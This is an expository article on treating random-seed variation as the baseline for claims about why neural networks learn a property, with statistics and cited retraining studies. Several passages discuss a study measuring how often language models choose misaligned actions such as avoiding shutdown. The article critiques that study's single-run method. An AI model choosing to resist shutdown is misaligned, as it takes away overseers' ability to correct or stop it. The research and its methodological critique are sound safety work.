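# Random-seed variation as the baseline for claims about why neural networks learn a property

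## Why a single run cannot show what caused a property

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train the network, a program repeatedly passes examples through it, measures the error in the output and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. Several parts of this process are random, usually including the starting weights and the order of the examples. The random seed is the number that fixes these random choices. Training the same network on the same data with a different seed produces different final weights.

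A run is one complete training of a model. The training procedure is everything that stays the same when only the seed changes: the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the objective (the quantity that training reduces), the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the settings. The same procedure can produce many different models, and each run produces one of them. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run as a single sample from a probability distribution over models, and the shape of that distribution as dependent on the training data.

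Researchers often want to know why a model has some property, such as a habit, a bias or a way of computing its answers. The most direct method is a retraining contrast, in which they train networks under two conditions that differ in one feature and see whether the property changes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether text about AI systems, much of it about AIs that deceive people or seize power, makes language models behave worse. They trained one model with 6.9 billion weights on ordinary web text, and another of the same design on web text with most material about AI filtered out. Both models answered questions that let them choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and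 the filtered model 31%. Tice and colleagues conclude that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment.

The property faded when the data was removed, but this comparison cannot show that the data explains the property, because it had only one model on each side. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 (a data-centre processor). If a second run on the ordinary text, with a new seed, had also scored 31%, the change of seed could account for the drop without any effect from the filtering. Nobody knows what that second run would have scored.

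The error bars in Tice and colleagues' paper cover eight variations of the prompt, so they show how much one model's score changes with the wording, not how much it would change if the model were trained again. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat training with different seeds, but they note that other work has found training surprisingly stable across seeds and that they also tested checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the last stage of training. The first point may be right, but evidence of general stability does not measure how much this particular property varies. The second helps less, because checkpoints from one run share the same random seed.

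### Models and procedures

The claim that one model chooses misaligned actions less often than another is about two sets of weights. It is easy to confuse with the claim that training without text about AI tends to produce models that choose such actions less often. The second claim is about a training procedure, and only that claim applies to the next model someone trains.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguished a model from a "learning approach" and measured how often ignoring the distinction leads to false differences. For each of seven language tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in a text, they trained 100,000 networks that differed only in seed. They split these at random into two equal groups and ran a standard significance test on pairs with one network from each group. Because both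 groups used the same approach, a test suited to comparing approaches should find a significant difference in about 5% of pairs. The test found one in 10.7% to 34.5% of pairs, depending on the task. When they trained 50 networks per side and compared only the best from each, as judged on separate data, the share was still between 9.4% and 29.1%.

The significance test was valid. It assesses whether one model would beat the other on further examples from the same source, and very often one would. Adding test questions therefore makes the researcher more certain that the two models differ, but doesn't help explain why. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) raised the same problem for the language model BERT in *The MultiBERTs*, and released 25 separately trained copies so that others could test claims about the training procedure.

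### The quantity at issue

A claim about a procedure needs a quantity that no single run can settle. Write $m_c(s)$ for the measured property in a run with seed $s$ under condition $c$. The quantity at issue is the difference between the two conditions in the average over seeds:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}_s[m_{\text{with}}(s)] - \mathbb{E}_s[m_{\text{without}}(s)]$$

If a run either has the property or lacks it, $m$ is 1 or 0, the average of $m$ is the frequency of the property, and $\delta$ is the difference between two frequencies. The seed baseline is the distribution of $m$ over runs of one procedure that differ only in seed. One run per condition gives one draw from each baseline, which is not enough to estimate the spread of either.

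Averages and frequencies suit the subject because data usually affects how likely a model is to learn something without fully determining whether it does. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes retraining experiments in which removing the documents relevant to a fact consistently made language models less likely to learn it, but did not always stop them.

The average over runs can still miss an effect of the training data because, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out, data may change the variance or the whole shape of the distribution while barely changing the mean. In a small curve-fitting task, they found that the training example with the most influence on the mean was different from the one with the most influence on the whole distribution. Removing the second example moved the average only modestly but made the network's output far less predictable from run to run. *f-INE* (2025) also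 defines an example's influence by comparing the distributions with and without it, after showing that three established methods of scoring influence gave inconsistent results when the data order changed. Most people who claim that data "explains" a property mean a difference in the average, but anyone making this claim should say which difference they mean.

### One run per condition

Suppose a property appears in half of all runs whether or not the data is included, so the data has no effect ($\delta = 0$). If we train one network with the data and one without, four results are equally likely: both networks have the property, neither has it, only the first has it, or only the second has it. The two networks therefore differ half the time. A quarter of the time, only the network trained with the data has the property, so the experiment appears to support the false hypothesis that the data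 caused it.

In practice the odds are often worse than that, because people tend to start investigating after noticing the property in a model, so the first run is certain to have it. If the property appears in half of runs with or without the suspected data, a single retraining without that data will lack the property half the time, and the data will wrongly look like the cause.

With three networks in each condition, if each has an even chance of having the property regardless of the data, the probability that all three trained with the data have it and all three trained without the data lack it is $(1/2)^6 = 1/64$, or about 1.6%. More generally, if the property appears with frequency $p$ in both conditions, the chance of this split with $n$ runs each is $[p(1-p)]^n$. This chance is highest when $p = 1/2$, but even a property that appears in one run out of ten gives a false confirmation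 9% of the time when $n = 1$.

A single pair of networks still provides some evidence. If the data fully determined the property, the pair would be certain to split as predicted. If a coin flip decided it for each network, the chance of that split would be 1/4. One pair that splits as predicted therefore favours the data by four to one, and three such pairs favour it by 64 to one. Four to one is a decent reason to train more networks, but not enough to publish a causal claim.

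Graded scores behave the same way. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe fine-tuning large language models (training already trained models further) to reason in Greek. For several weeks they treated differences in accuracy between training recipes as meaningful, and they built five more training datasets in response. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range of 7.7 points was wider than every difference they had been interpreting, so they had to drop five conclusions they had already written down.

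There are only three runs, and one bad run accounts for nearly all of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the between-run standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. This evidence is enough to justify withdrawing a claim, but not to estimate the noise reliably. The same three runs agreed closely on other measures. All of them reasoned in Greek throughout, and the typical length of their reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. A seed baseline therefore applies only to a particular property under a particular procedure, and a noisy accuracy score does not make every other measurement on the same models unreliable.

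Within a single comparison, the choice of seed can barely change one result and reverse another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports the effects of training a language model on an artificial language of matching brackets before training it on ordinary text. Over three seeds, the gain on a set of general tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on a test of English grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. With one seed, the researchers could have reported that brackets hurt grammar or that brackets help it, depending on the seed.

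The same mistake is possible with internal properties. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of an image classifier from different initial weights. The copies had similar accuracy, between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each copy, the team recorded which images the network represented as similar and which as different. In the deeper layers, two copies shared as little as 44% of the variance in that pattern. Networks trained on non-overlapping sets of images from the same categories differed by about as much. A researcher who trained one network on each set would therefore find a large difference in their representations, and would very likely attribute it to the images even though a change of seed alone produces a difference of that size.

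Background knowledge can sometimes replace a measured baseline. The language model Tülu 3 tends to add the words "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part mathematics problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this to a batch of fine-tuning data containing the phrase. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, and across a grid of data mixtures, the rate changed with the number of examples that contained or lacked it. Seed variation is an unlikely explanation because nobody expects shuffling the data to produce that exact sentence, and the results are consistent across the grid's many training runs.

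*Alignment Pretraining* compares only one pair of models to test the effect of filtering the training data. The unfiltered model made misaligned choices on 45% of two-option questions and the filtered model on 31%, a difference that seed variation could explain. The paper has stronger evidence for the effect of adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, which cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Large drops appeared again in separately trained models that received such documents only late in training.

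### What averaging over seeds leaves out

Averaging over seeds is a statistical precaution, but Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that it is also a decision about what the explanation covers. Any scientific theory requires choices about what to explain, what to treat as a confounder and what to take as given. For example, one theory takes temperature as a basic quantity, while a deeper one explains it as the movement of particles. Researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds make such a choice, often without noticing. They treat whatever varies with the seed as noise, so their explanation does not cover it.

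Biderman and colleagues want researchers to choose deliberately between explaining one trained model and explaining the training procedure. Most studies of a language model's internal mechanism examine one model, and often only one checkpoint. If the neurons involved in the mechanism change from run to run, then a finding about what neuron 347 in layer 8 detects is a detail of one model. A theory of the training procedure would need a description that still holds when the seed changes.

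Their argument also applies to researchers who average over seeds. For the property that appears in half of all runs, the average is correctly 50%, but it doesn't explain why one run has the property and another lacks it. Explaining that difference requires looking at what the seed changed in each run, perhaps the initial weights or the order of the examples.

Biderman and colleagues consider it more scientific to ask why a model developed a behaviour than to ask why it gave a certain answer, though they write that the second question is useful for purposes such as checking a product. This ranking will not suit everyone, because after an accident people want an explanation of the model that caused it and have little interest in the models that other training runs might have produced.

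### Claims about one model

For a claim about one model, one run can be enough. Finding out how often a given model chooses the misaligned action takes test questions and no further training. Even a causal claim can be well defined, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show. Let $f$ be some measurement on a model retrained on an altered dataset, and $\hat f$ a prediction of it from the dataset alone. Averaged over the randomness of training, the squared error of the prediction splits in two:

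$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f)^2] = (\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2 + \mathbb{E}[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2]$$

A better prediction shrinks the first term, but the second is the variance between runs, which no knowledge of the data can reduce. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice. Retraining once without certain examples then shows exactly how this specific model would have turned out without them. Their method estimates that result without retraining. When a random 1% of a small image classifier's training images were removed, the method's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true results, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Averaging such results over many seeds again gives a claim about the training procedure.

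If both runs shared every random choice, a single pair like the one in *Alignment Pretraining* could therefore support the causal claim that removing the text about AI lowered the score with this seed. That claim would be narrow, because with another seed the same removal might have raised the score. And if small changes in training can determine whether a model learns the property, removing an equal amount of text about gardening might have had the same effect.

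## Deciding what the seed should vary

A new seed may change every random choice in training or only some of them. If too few of these choices differ between runs, the seed baseline is too narrow, and an ordinary difference between runs looks like an effect.

### Where randomness enters training

The program usually draws the initial weights from a bell curve centred on zero. They have to differ because neurons that started out identical would tend to learn the same thing.

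The order of the examples matters throughout training. The program shuffles the data, divides it into small batches and updates the weights after each one, so a different order produces a different series of updates. In language models, shuffling can also change the examples themselves. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by comparing ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The training software shuffles documents before joining them into sequences of fixed length, so each seed produced different sequences from the same text.

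Some techniques add randomness on purpose. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units during each update, and data augmentation alters the examples, for instance by flipping or cropping images. A researcher can turn either off, but that changes the training procedure.

Hardware and software add randomness that no seed controls. A graphics processor (GPU) performs many additions at once, and the order in which they finish varies. The GPU rounds after each addition, so the order affects the last digits of the total. Pham, Qian and colleagues describe two more causes in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*. Software libraries often time several methods for the same calculation and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs. Parallel processes that prepare the data can also deliver it in a different order even when the shuffle is fixed.

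To isolate one source of variation, a researcher gives each source its own seed, changes one seed and holds the others constant. Hardware noise has no seed, so the researcher has to switch it off. Pham and colleagues recommend loading data with a single process and restricting the library to methods that always give the same result. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports that this restriction slows the library down by about 15%. These steps may still not be enough, since Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, got different results from different GPU models and software versions, and one of their five training programs never became fully repeatable.

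### Measuring the sources separately

Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained it 100 times for each source of randomness and measured how much its accuracy, which averaged about 90%, varied between runs. The standard deviation was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for the order of examples, 0.23 for data augmentation, 0.22 for hardware noise, and 0.26 when all four varied at once. If the four sources had contributed independently, their variances would have added, giving a combined standard deviation of about 0.47.

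The effects of the different sources of randomness don't add up because training amplifies any small difference. In another 100 runs, Summers and Dinneen changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 percentage points, and pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when every source varied. A model without hidden layers showed no spread in accuracy after the same change. On the easy task of recognizing handwritten digits, the change produced only about half as much disagreement as varying every source.

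Fine-tuned language models show a similar pattern. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT a total of 2,100 times across four tasks. Each run added a final layer with random initial weights, which made up 0.0006% of the model. On three tasks, they combined each of 25 seeds for that layer with each of 25 seeds for the order of training examples. On the fourth, which had more data, they used 15 of each.

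On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across all 625 runs. The standard deviation averaged 6.6 among runs with the same initial weights and 6.7 among runs with the same data order. If the initial weights had accounted for half the variance, fixing them would have reduced the standard deviation to about 4.9. Fixing one seed therefore removes very little noise. Each combination of seeds had only one run, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of particular combinations from other sources of the remaining variance, such as hardware.

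Dodge and colleagues also report that the best and worst seeds differ significantly on every task, but they picked those seeds after seeing the results. Even if none of the 25 seeds made a difference, the best and worst would typically be about 2.8 standard errors apart, which corresponds to a p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) below 0.01. Several of the reported p-values are no smaller than this selection would typically produce. But the p-value for initial weights on a paraphrase task was 0.000002, which is far too small for the selection to explain.

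Pham and colleagues tested how much variation remains when every seed is fixed. They trained six image classifiers in sets of 16 runs, some sets with ordinary randomness and others with identical seeds. For the largest network, the accuracy gap between the best and worst run was 2.8 points with ordinary randomness and 2.9 with identical seeds. These are the largest gaps across many software versions, on a test set of only 2,500 images, so a typical gap would be smaller. Still, fixing the seed did not make this network's accuracy noticeably more stable. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 83.8% did not know or were unsure whether hardware and software could cause such differences.

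In 16 runs of LeNet5, a small network, with ordinary randomness, four learned almost nothing, and accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. With identical seeds, which left only hardware noise, all 16 runs were within 1.2 points of each other. Pham and colleagues attribute the failures to unlucky initial weights. A researcher who kept one good set of initial weights and varied only the hardware noise would not have discovered that training often fails.

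### How early two runs diverge

Training one network part of the way, copying it and finishing each copy with a different seed takes less compute than training every run from scratch. Whether this gives a fair baseline depends on how much of the outcome the shared training has already determined.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of a network with different data orders and augmentation. They blended the final weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each blend. If the error stays low across all blends, the copies have ended up in the same region of possible weights, whereas a rise in error means a barrier separates them. When the copies separated at the start of training, all but the smallest network showed a large barrier, with some blends doing no better than random guessing. The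 barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first 1.5% of training for one network and the first 20% for another.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all randomness from training and disturbed one of two identical copies of a network. Disturbing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so they also rearranged one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. The barrier remained, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

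Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then let them vary. The spread in accuracy was nearly as large as if the runs had differed from the start. This is compatible with the results above because the experiments measured different things. Two networks can be in the same region of possible weights and still differ in accuracy or in their answers to individual questions. Runs that separate late may therefore give a reasonable baseline for accuracy, but they could easily miss variation in how the network computes its answers, so starting each run from scratch is safer for a claim about mechanism.

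### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

This problem is worse for language models, because researchers usually download one pretrained model and fine-tune it with several seeds. All the runs then share the initial weights and data order of a single pretraining run. If the claim is about pretraining, for example that a certain kind of text gives models a bias, the experiment has only one independent run in each condition, however many times the researcher fine-tunes each model.

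Suppose a researcher pretrains $P$ models and fine-tunes each one $F$ times. Let $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ be the standard deviation due to the pretraining seed and $\sigma_{\text{fine}}$ the standard deviation due to the fine-tuning seed. The variance of the average score is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar m) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{fine}}^2}{PF}$$

Fine-tuning the same pretrained model more times reduces only the error from fine-tuning seeds. Suppose pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds each contribute a standard deviation of 2 points. With a hundred fine-tunes of one BERT checkpoint, the spread between them suggests that the average is accurate to about 0.2 points. But the average has a standard error of about 2.0 points as an estimate for the pretraining procedure. Fine-tuning five pretrained models once each would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points.

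Changing only the fine-tuning seed can produce large variation, as it did for Dodge and colleagues, but it doesn't measure the variation from pretraining. Two of the ten largest models that van der Wal and colleagues trained had sudden spikes in their training error and ended with unusual accuracy. If one of those two had been the only model available, changing the fine-tuning seed would not have revealed that it was unusual, because every fine-tuned copy would have started from it.

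Fine-tuned copies also tend to reach a narrower range of solutions. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks could withstand much larger disturbances than networks with random weights before a barrier appeared. But on two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable of the three they tested. The variation between fine-tuning runs may therefore not be a fixed fraction of the variation between pretraining runs.

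If the claim is only about fine-tuning a particular model, such as a widely used public checkpoint, the fine-tuning seed is the right one to vary. The result then applies to that checkpoint and might not hold for another.

### Why sharing a seed number does not pair two runs

When two architectures are each trained with seeds 1 to 5, the two runs with seed 1 usually have only the seed number in common, though researchers often treat them as a pair.

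The seed determines the sequence of numbers that a random number generator produces. The program uses these numbers in order, first for the initial weights and then for other choices. A larger first layer uses more of them, so all the later layers receive different numbers. If dropout and shuffling use the same generator, they change too. Bouthillier and colleagues used a version of PyTorch (a common training library) that had a single generator for the whole program. To control the initial weights and dropout separately, they had to reset the generator between the two.

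Reusing a seed number can reproduce the same initial weights when the architecture is the same. Dodge and colleagues used a final layer of the same shape for four tasks, so each seed for that layer produced the same initial weights on every task. One of these seeds ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. When architectures differ, a researcher can still keep the order of examples the same by giving the shuffle its own random number generator.

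Two training runs may produce different results even when they start from the same weights. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, models with almost identical initial weights disagreed nearly as often as models with unrelated initial weights. Runs that start from the same pretrained checkpoint share far more than a random initialization, so they are better candidates for a paired comparison.

### Whether varying the seed is enough

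In the opinion piece *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that varying only the seed is a risky way to compare training procedures. He examined 85 papers on language processing and classed 48 as making risky use of seeds. Half of those used a single fixed seed, and the other half compared the performance of methods over runs that varied only in seed. The remaining 37 used seeds in ways he considers safe, such as choosing the best model, combining several models or measuring a method's sensitivity to the seed.

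Bethard's objection depends on what the comparison is for. To find the best model each architecture can produce, a researcher should search for a good seed as for any other setting, because most seeds give models that nobody would choose. To compare everything each architecture tends to produce, the researcher should vary the other settings as well, because runs that differ only in seed are "a small biased slice" of the possible models.

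The advice to search for a good seed does not suit claims about why networks learn a property, because picking the best run discards the distribution that the claim is about. It can also raise the score substantially. The best of Dodge and colleagues' 625 runs on the sentence task scored 77.3%, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model.

Suppose a researcher tunes the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, for one architecture and then uses it for another. With a hundred seeds per architecture, they could measure the difference between the two very precisely, but the learning rate might explain all of it.

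Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much these other choices matter. On five tasks, they varied one source of variation at a time, using 200 seeds for each. They also drew new training and test sets from the available data and repeated the search for good settings 20 times. Changing the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of examples and the search for settings each caused about as much as the initial weights.

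The large effect of the data should be interpreted with care, because the test examples changed along with the training examples. On the three classification tasks where this was checked, the spread was close to what testing on a limited number of examples would produce by itself. Much of the spread may therefore reflect which examples were in the test set rather than what the networks learned. To find out whether the training sample matters, a researcher should draw new training sets but keep the same large test set.

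Choices that stay fixed also limit what extra seeds can achieve. If $k$ runs each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the choices they share give them an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar m) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\sigma^2$$

As $k$ grows, the first term disappears but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs is no better than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found something close to this on the task where varying only the initial weights worked best. There, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights estimated average performance about as well as two runs that varied everything, including the search for settings. Varying everything except the settings worked much better on most tasks, and 100 such runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when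 each run had its own search.

This limit applies only if the claim extends beyond the choices that stayed fixed. If a researcher claims that a certain set of documents causes a bias, given a particular corpus, architecture and learning rate, the claim is about one training procedure, so seed variation is the right baseline. Varying the learning rate would add noise from procedures that the claim does not cover. Bethard himself accepts runs that differ only in seed when nothing else can vary.

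Seed variation is also the sensible starting point for broader claims. If an effect does not stand out from seed variation under the original settings, those runs give no reason to expect it under others. If it does, the next step is to repeat the contrast with other data or settings, using a few seeds for each. A claim about a type of document also needs a control in which the researcher removes the same amount of unrelated text, preferably selected at random anew for each run.

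| Claim | What must vary between runs | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| This model has the property | Nothing in training, only the test questions | The model |
| Removing these examples changed the outcome for this seed | Only whether the examples are present | Every random choice, including hardware noise |
| This procedure tends to produce the property | Initial weights, example order and all other random choices in training | Data, architecture and settings |
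| A feature of fine-tuning causes the property in models built from this checkpoint | All random choices in fine-tuning | The pretrained checkpoint |
| A feature of pretraining causes the property | The pretraining seed, and the fine-tuning seed if there is fine-tuning | Data and settings, apart from the feature under test |
| A type of data causes the property in general | All seeds, the sample of that data and the rest of the training set | Architecture and settings, if the claim names them |
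| One architecture or objective favours the property more than another | All seeds, and settings chosen separately for each condition | The data, if the claim names it |

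## Measuring how far behaviour varies between runs

After deciding what the seed should vary, a researcher trains several models with different seeds and measures the claimed property in each one. A small spread in accuracy on an ordinary test does not show that the property also varies little, because models with the same accuracy can differ widely in other ways.

### One hundred copies of BERT

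In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint 100 times. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the added final layer and the order of the training examples.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training examples came from the MNLI dataset. On new examples from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models chose the same label for 93.1% of the examples on average. Of the 9,815 examples, all the models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

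McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model can do well on MNLI with shortcuts like this, but this one would lead it to conclude wrongly that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS asks only whether the first sentence implies the second, so guessing would score 50%. On pairs that swap the subject and object, the 100 models scored from 0% to 66%.

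Swapped pairs are one of five subcases in the lexical-overlap category, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Across the whole category, the range was somewhat narrower, from 5% to 55%.

| Test | Example | Range over 100 runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | | 83.6–84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 points |
| HANS, whole lexical-overlap category | | 5–55% | 28% | 12 points |
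| Subcase: subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0–66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Subcase: preposition | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4–76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Subcase: relative clause | "The actors saw the author who the judge advised" / "The author saw the judge" | 9–67% | 33% | 14 points |
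| Subcase: conjunction | "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" / "The athlete saw the judge" | 12–72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Subcase: passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0–4% | 1% | 1 point |

If results on the five subcases were uncorrelated across runs, their average would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The actual standard deviation is 12 points, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.8, so a model that does well on swapped pairs usually does well on most of the other constructions. The runs seem to differ mainly in how heavily they rely on the shortcut, and less in how they handle separate details of grammar.

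On the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS where the shortcut gives the right answer, no run scored below 93%. Two other shortcuts that HANS targets led nearly all the models to wrong answers, and the category averages for those shortcuts had standard deviations of only 2 and 4 points.

Suppose a researcher adds grammar exercises to the fine-tuning data, trains one model, and sees accuracy on swapped pairs rise from 19% to 40%. Two runs of the original procedure would typically differ by about 24 points ($17 \times \sqrt{2}$), so a rise of 21 points is not unusual. A researcher who used the spread in MNLI accuracy as the baseline would mistake the rise for an effect of more than 40 standard deviations.

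All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the models would vary more if the pretraining were repeated too. They attribute the variation to the many equally good solutions that training can reach, and later work has found that the models do occupy separate regions of weight space.

### Why an ordinary test leaves behaviour open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) give a general account of results like these in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Neither the data nor the objective favours one of these models, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one training produces. The models may behave very differently on other data, although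 researchers often treat them as interchangeable because their test scores match.

Even without underspecification, training data can favour a shortcut so strongly that any model that does well on that data will fail elsewhere. In that case every run should fail in the same way, whereas underspecification makes the runs disagree. Both patterns appear in the BERT results. Every run failed on passives, so the cause is probably something the runs share, such as the MNLI data or the pretrained checkpoint. On swapped pairs, those shared features did not determine the outcome, and the seed made a large difference.

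To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train several models that differ only in seed and compare them on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. Some stress tests score the model separately on subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a different source, such as a new type of camera. A third kind alters one detail of an input to check whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

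D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of a larger one called BiT. The ordinary test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The stress tests used ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, pixelated and otherwise distorted versions of such photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. Runs that scored almost the same on the ordinary test differed more on some of the stress tests. They also found differences between runs in medical imaging, where they trained ten models to assess photographs of the retina and ten to identify skin conditions.

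Stress tests reveal variation only in behaviour that someone has thought to test. If 50 runs behave similarly on pixelated images, they could still behave differently on sketches.

### How much of the spread comes from the test

Two runs may score differently on a test partly by luck, because each model happens to get some borderline questions right and others wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that on ordinary tests this luck can account for nearly all the variation. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. But when he split the test images in half, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so they had mostly been lucky with particular images.

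Jordan derived a way to estimate how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of test examples. For each of the $n$ examples in the test set, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the fraction of runs that get it wrong. If a mistake on one example had no connection with mistakes on the others, the variance of the score across runs would be $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. The estimator subtracts this amount from the variance that the runs actually show:

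$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

Variation from unrelated mistakes averages out as the test set grows. The remaining variation comes from mistakes that tend to occur together in the same run, and the formula is equivalent to averaging the covariance between pairs of examples. This covariance was very small on CIFAR-10. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Over the whole test set, unrelated mistakes alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the total of 0.149. The estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution is 0.033 points.

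The same calculation shows a difference between two versions of BERT. Jordan fine-tuned each version 1,000 times on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimate for the underlying distribution | Share of variance due to real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

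Choosing the best of many BERT-base runs would gain almost nothing on new sentences, but with BERT-large the gain would be real. The length of training also matters. When Jordan trained his CIFAR-10 classifier for 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the test-set standard deviation was 0.56 points, of which an estimated 0.52 reflected real differences between runs.

For a retraining contrast, the result shows when a larger test set can replace additional runs. With an unlimited test set, the standard deviation would fall from 0.80 to 0.21 points for BERT-base, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for BERT-large, so a researcher using BERT-large would still need more runs. A comparison on the original test set should use the full 0.80 or 2.24 as its baseline, because chance differences on the particular test questions also affect it. The estimator requires each run's answer to every question, and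 with only a few runs it is imprecise and can give a negative variance.

Jordan gives a shortcut for tasks with two possible answers. If the average error rate is $e$ on a test of $n$ questions, the variance of the score due to the test's limited size is about $e/2n$. With 1,000 questions and a 10% error rate, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. The formula assumes that about 30% of the images that 30% of runs label as cats are actually cats, and likewise for other percentages. Across 511 two-way tasks made from CIFAR-10, its predictions were very close to the measured spread. The assumption fails badly on HANS, where nearly every run wrongly accepts the passive pairs.

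Language models that write out their answers add another source of noise, because the program usually picks each word partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports testing nine models 20 times each, with a different seed for generating the answers each time. The standard deviation of a model's score was between 5 and 15 points, without any retraining. The variation was largest on two mathematics tests with 30 and 40 questions, where one more correct answer raises the score by about three points. If a researcher tests each training run once under these conditions, most of the apparent seed baseline could come from randomness in generating the answers. Testing each run $k$ times and averaging the scores divides that part of the variance by $k$.

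### When test data differ from training data

Runs can vary more on test sets unlike the training data, so Jordan's results on ordinary tests don't show that all runs are practically the same. He also trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and applied the estimator to several test sets. The estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary ImageNet test and 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection designed to match the original. It was higher on the test sets that differ from the training data: 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, and 0.257 on a set of sketches.

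The estimator remains valid on these tests because its derivation makes no assumption about the training data. However, mistakes are no longer nearly independent. A run that misclassifies one sketch is more likely to misclassify others, so a longer test cannot average out the resulting differences between runs.

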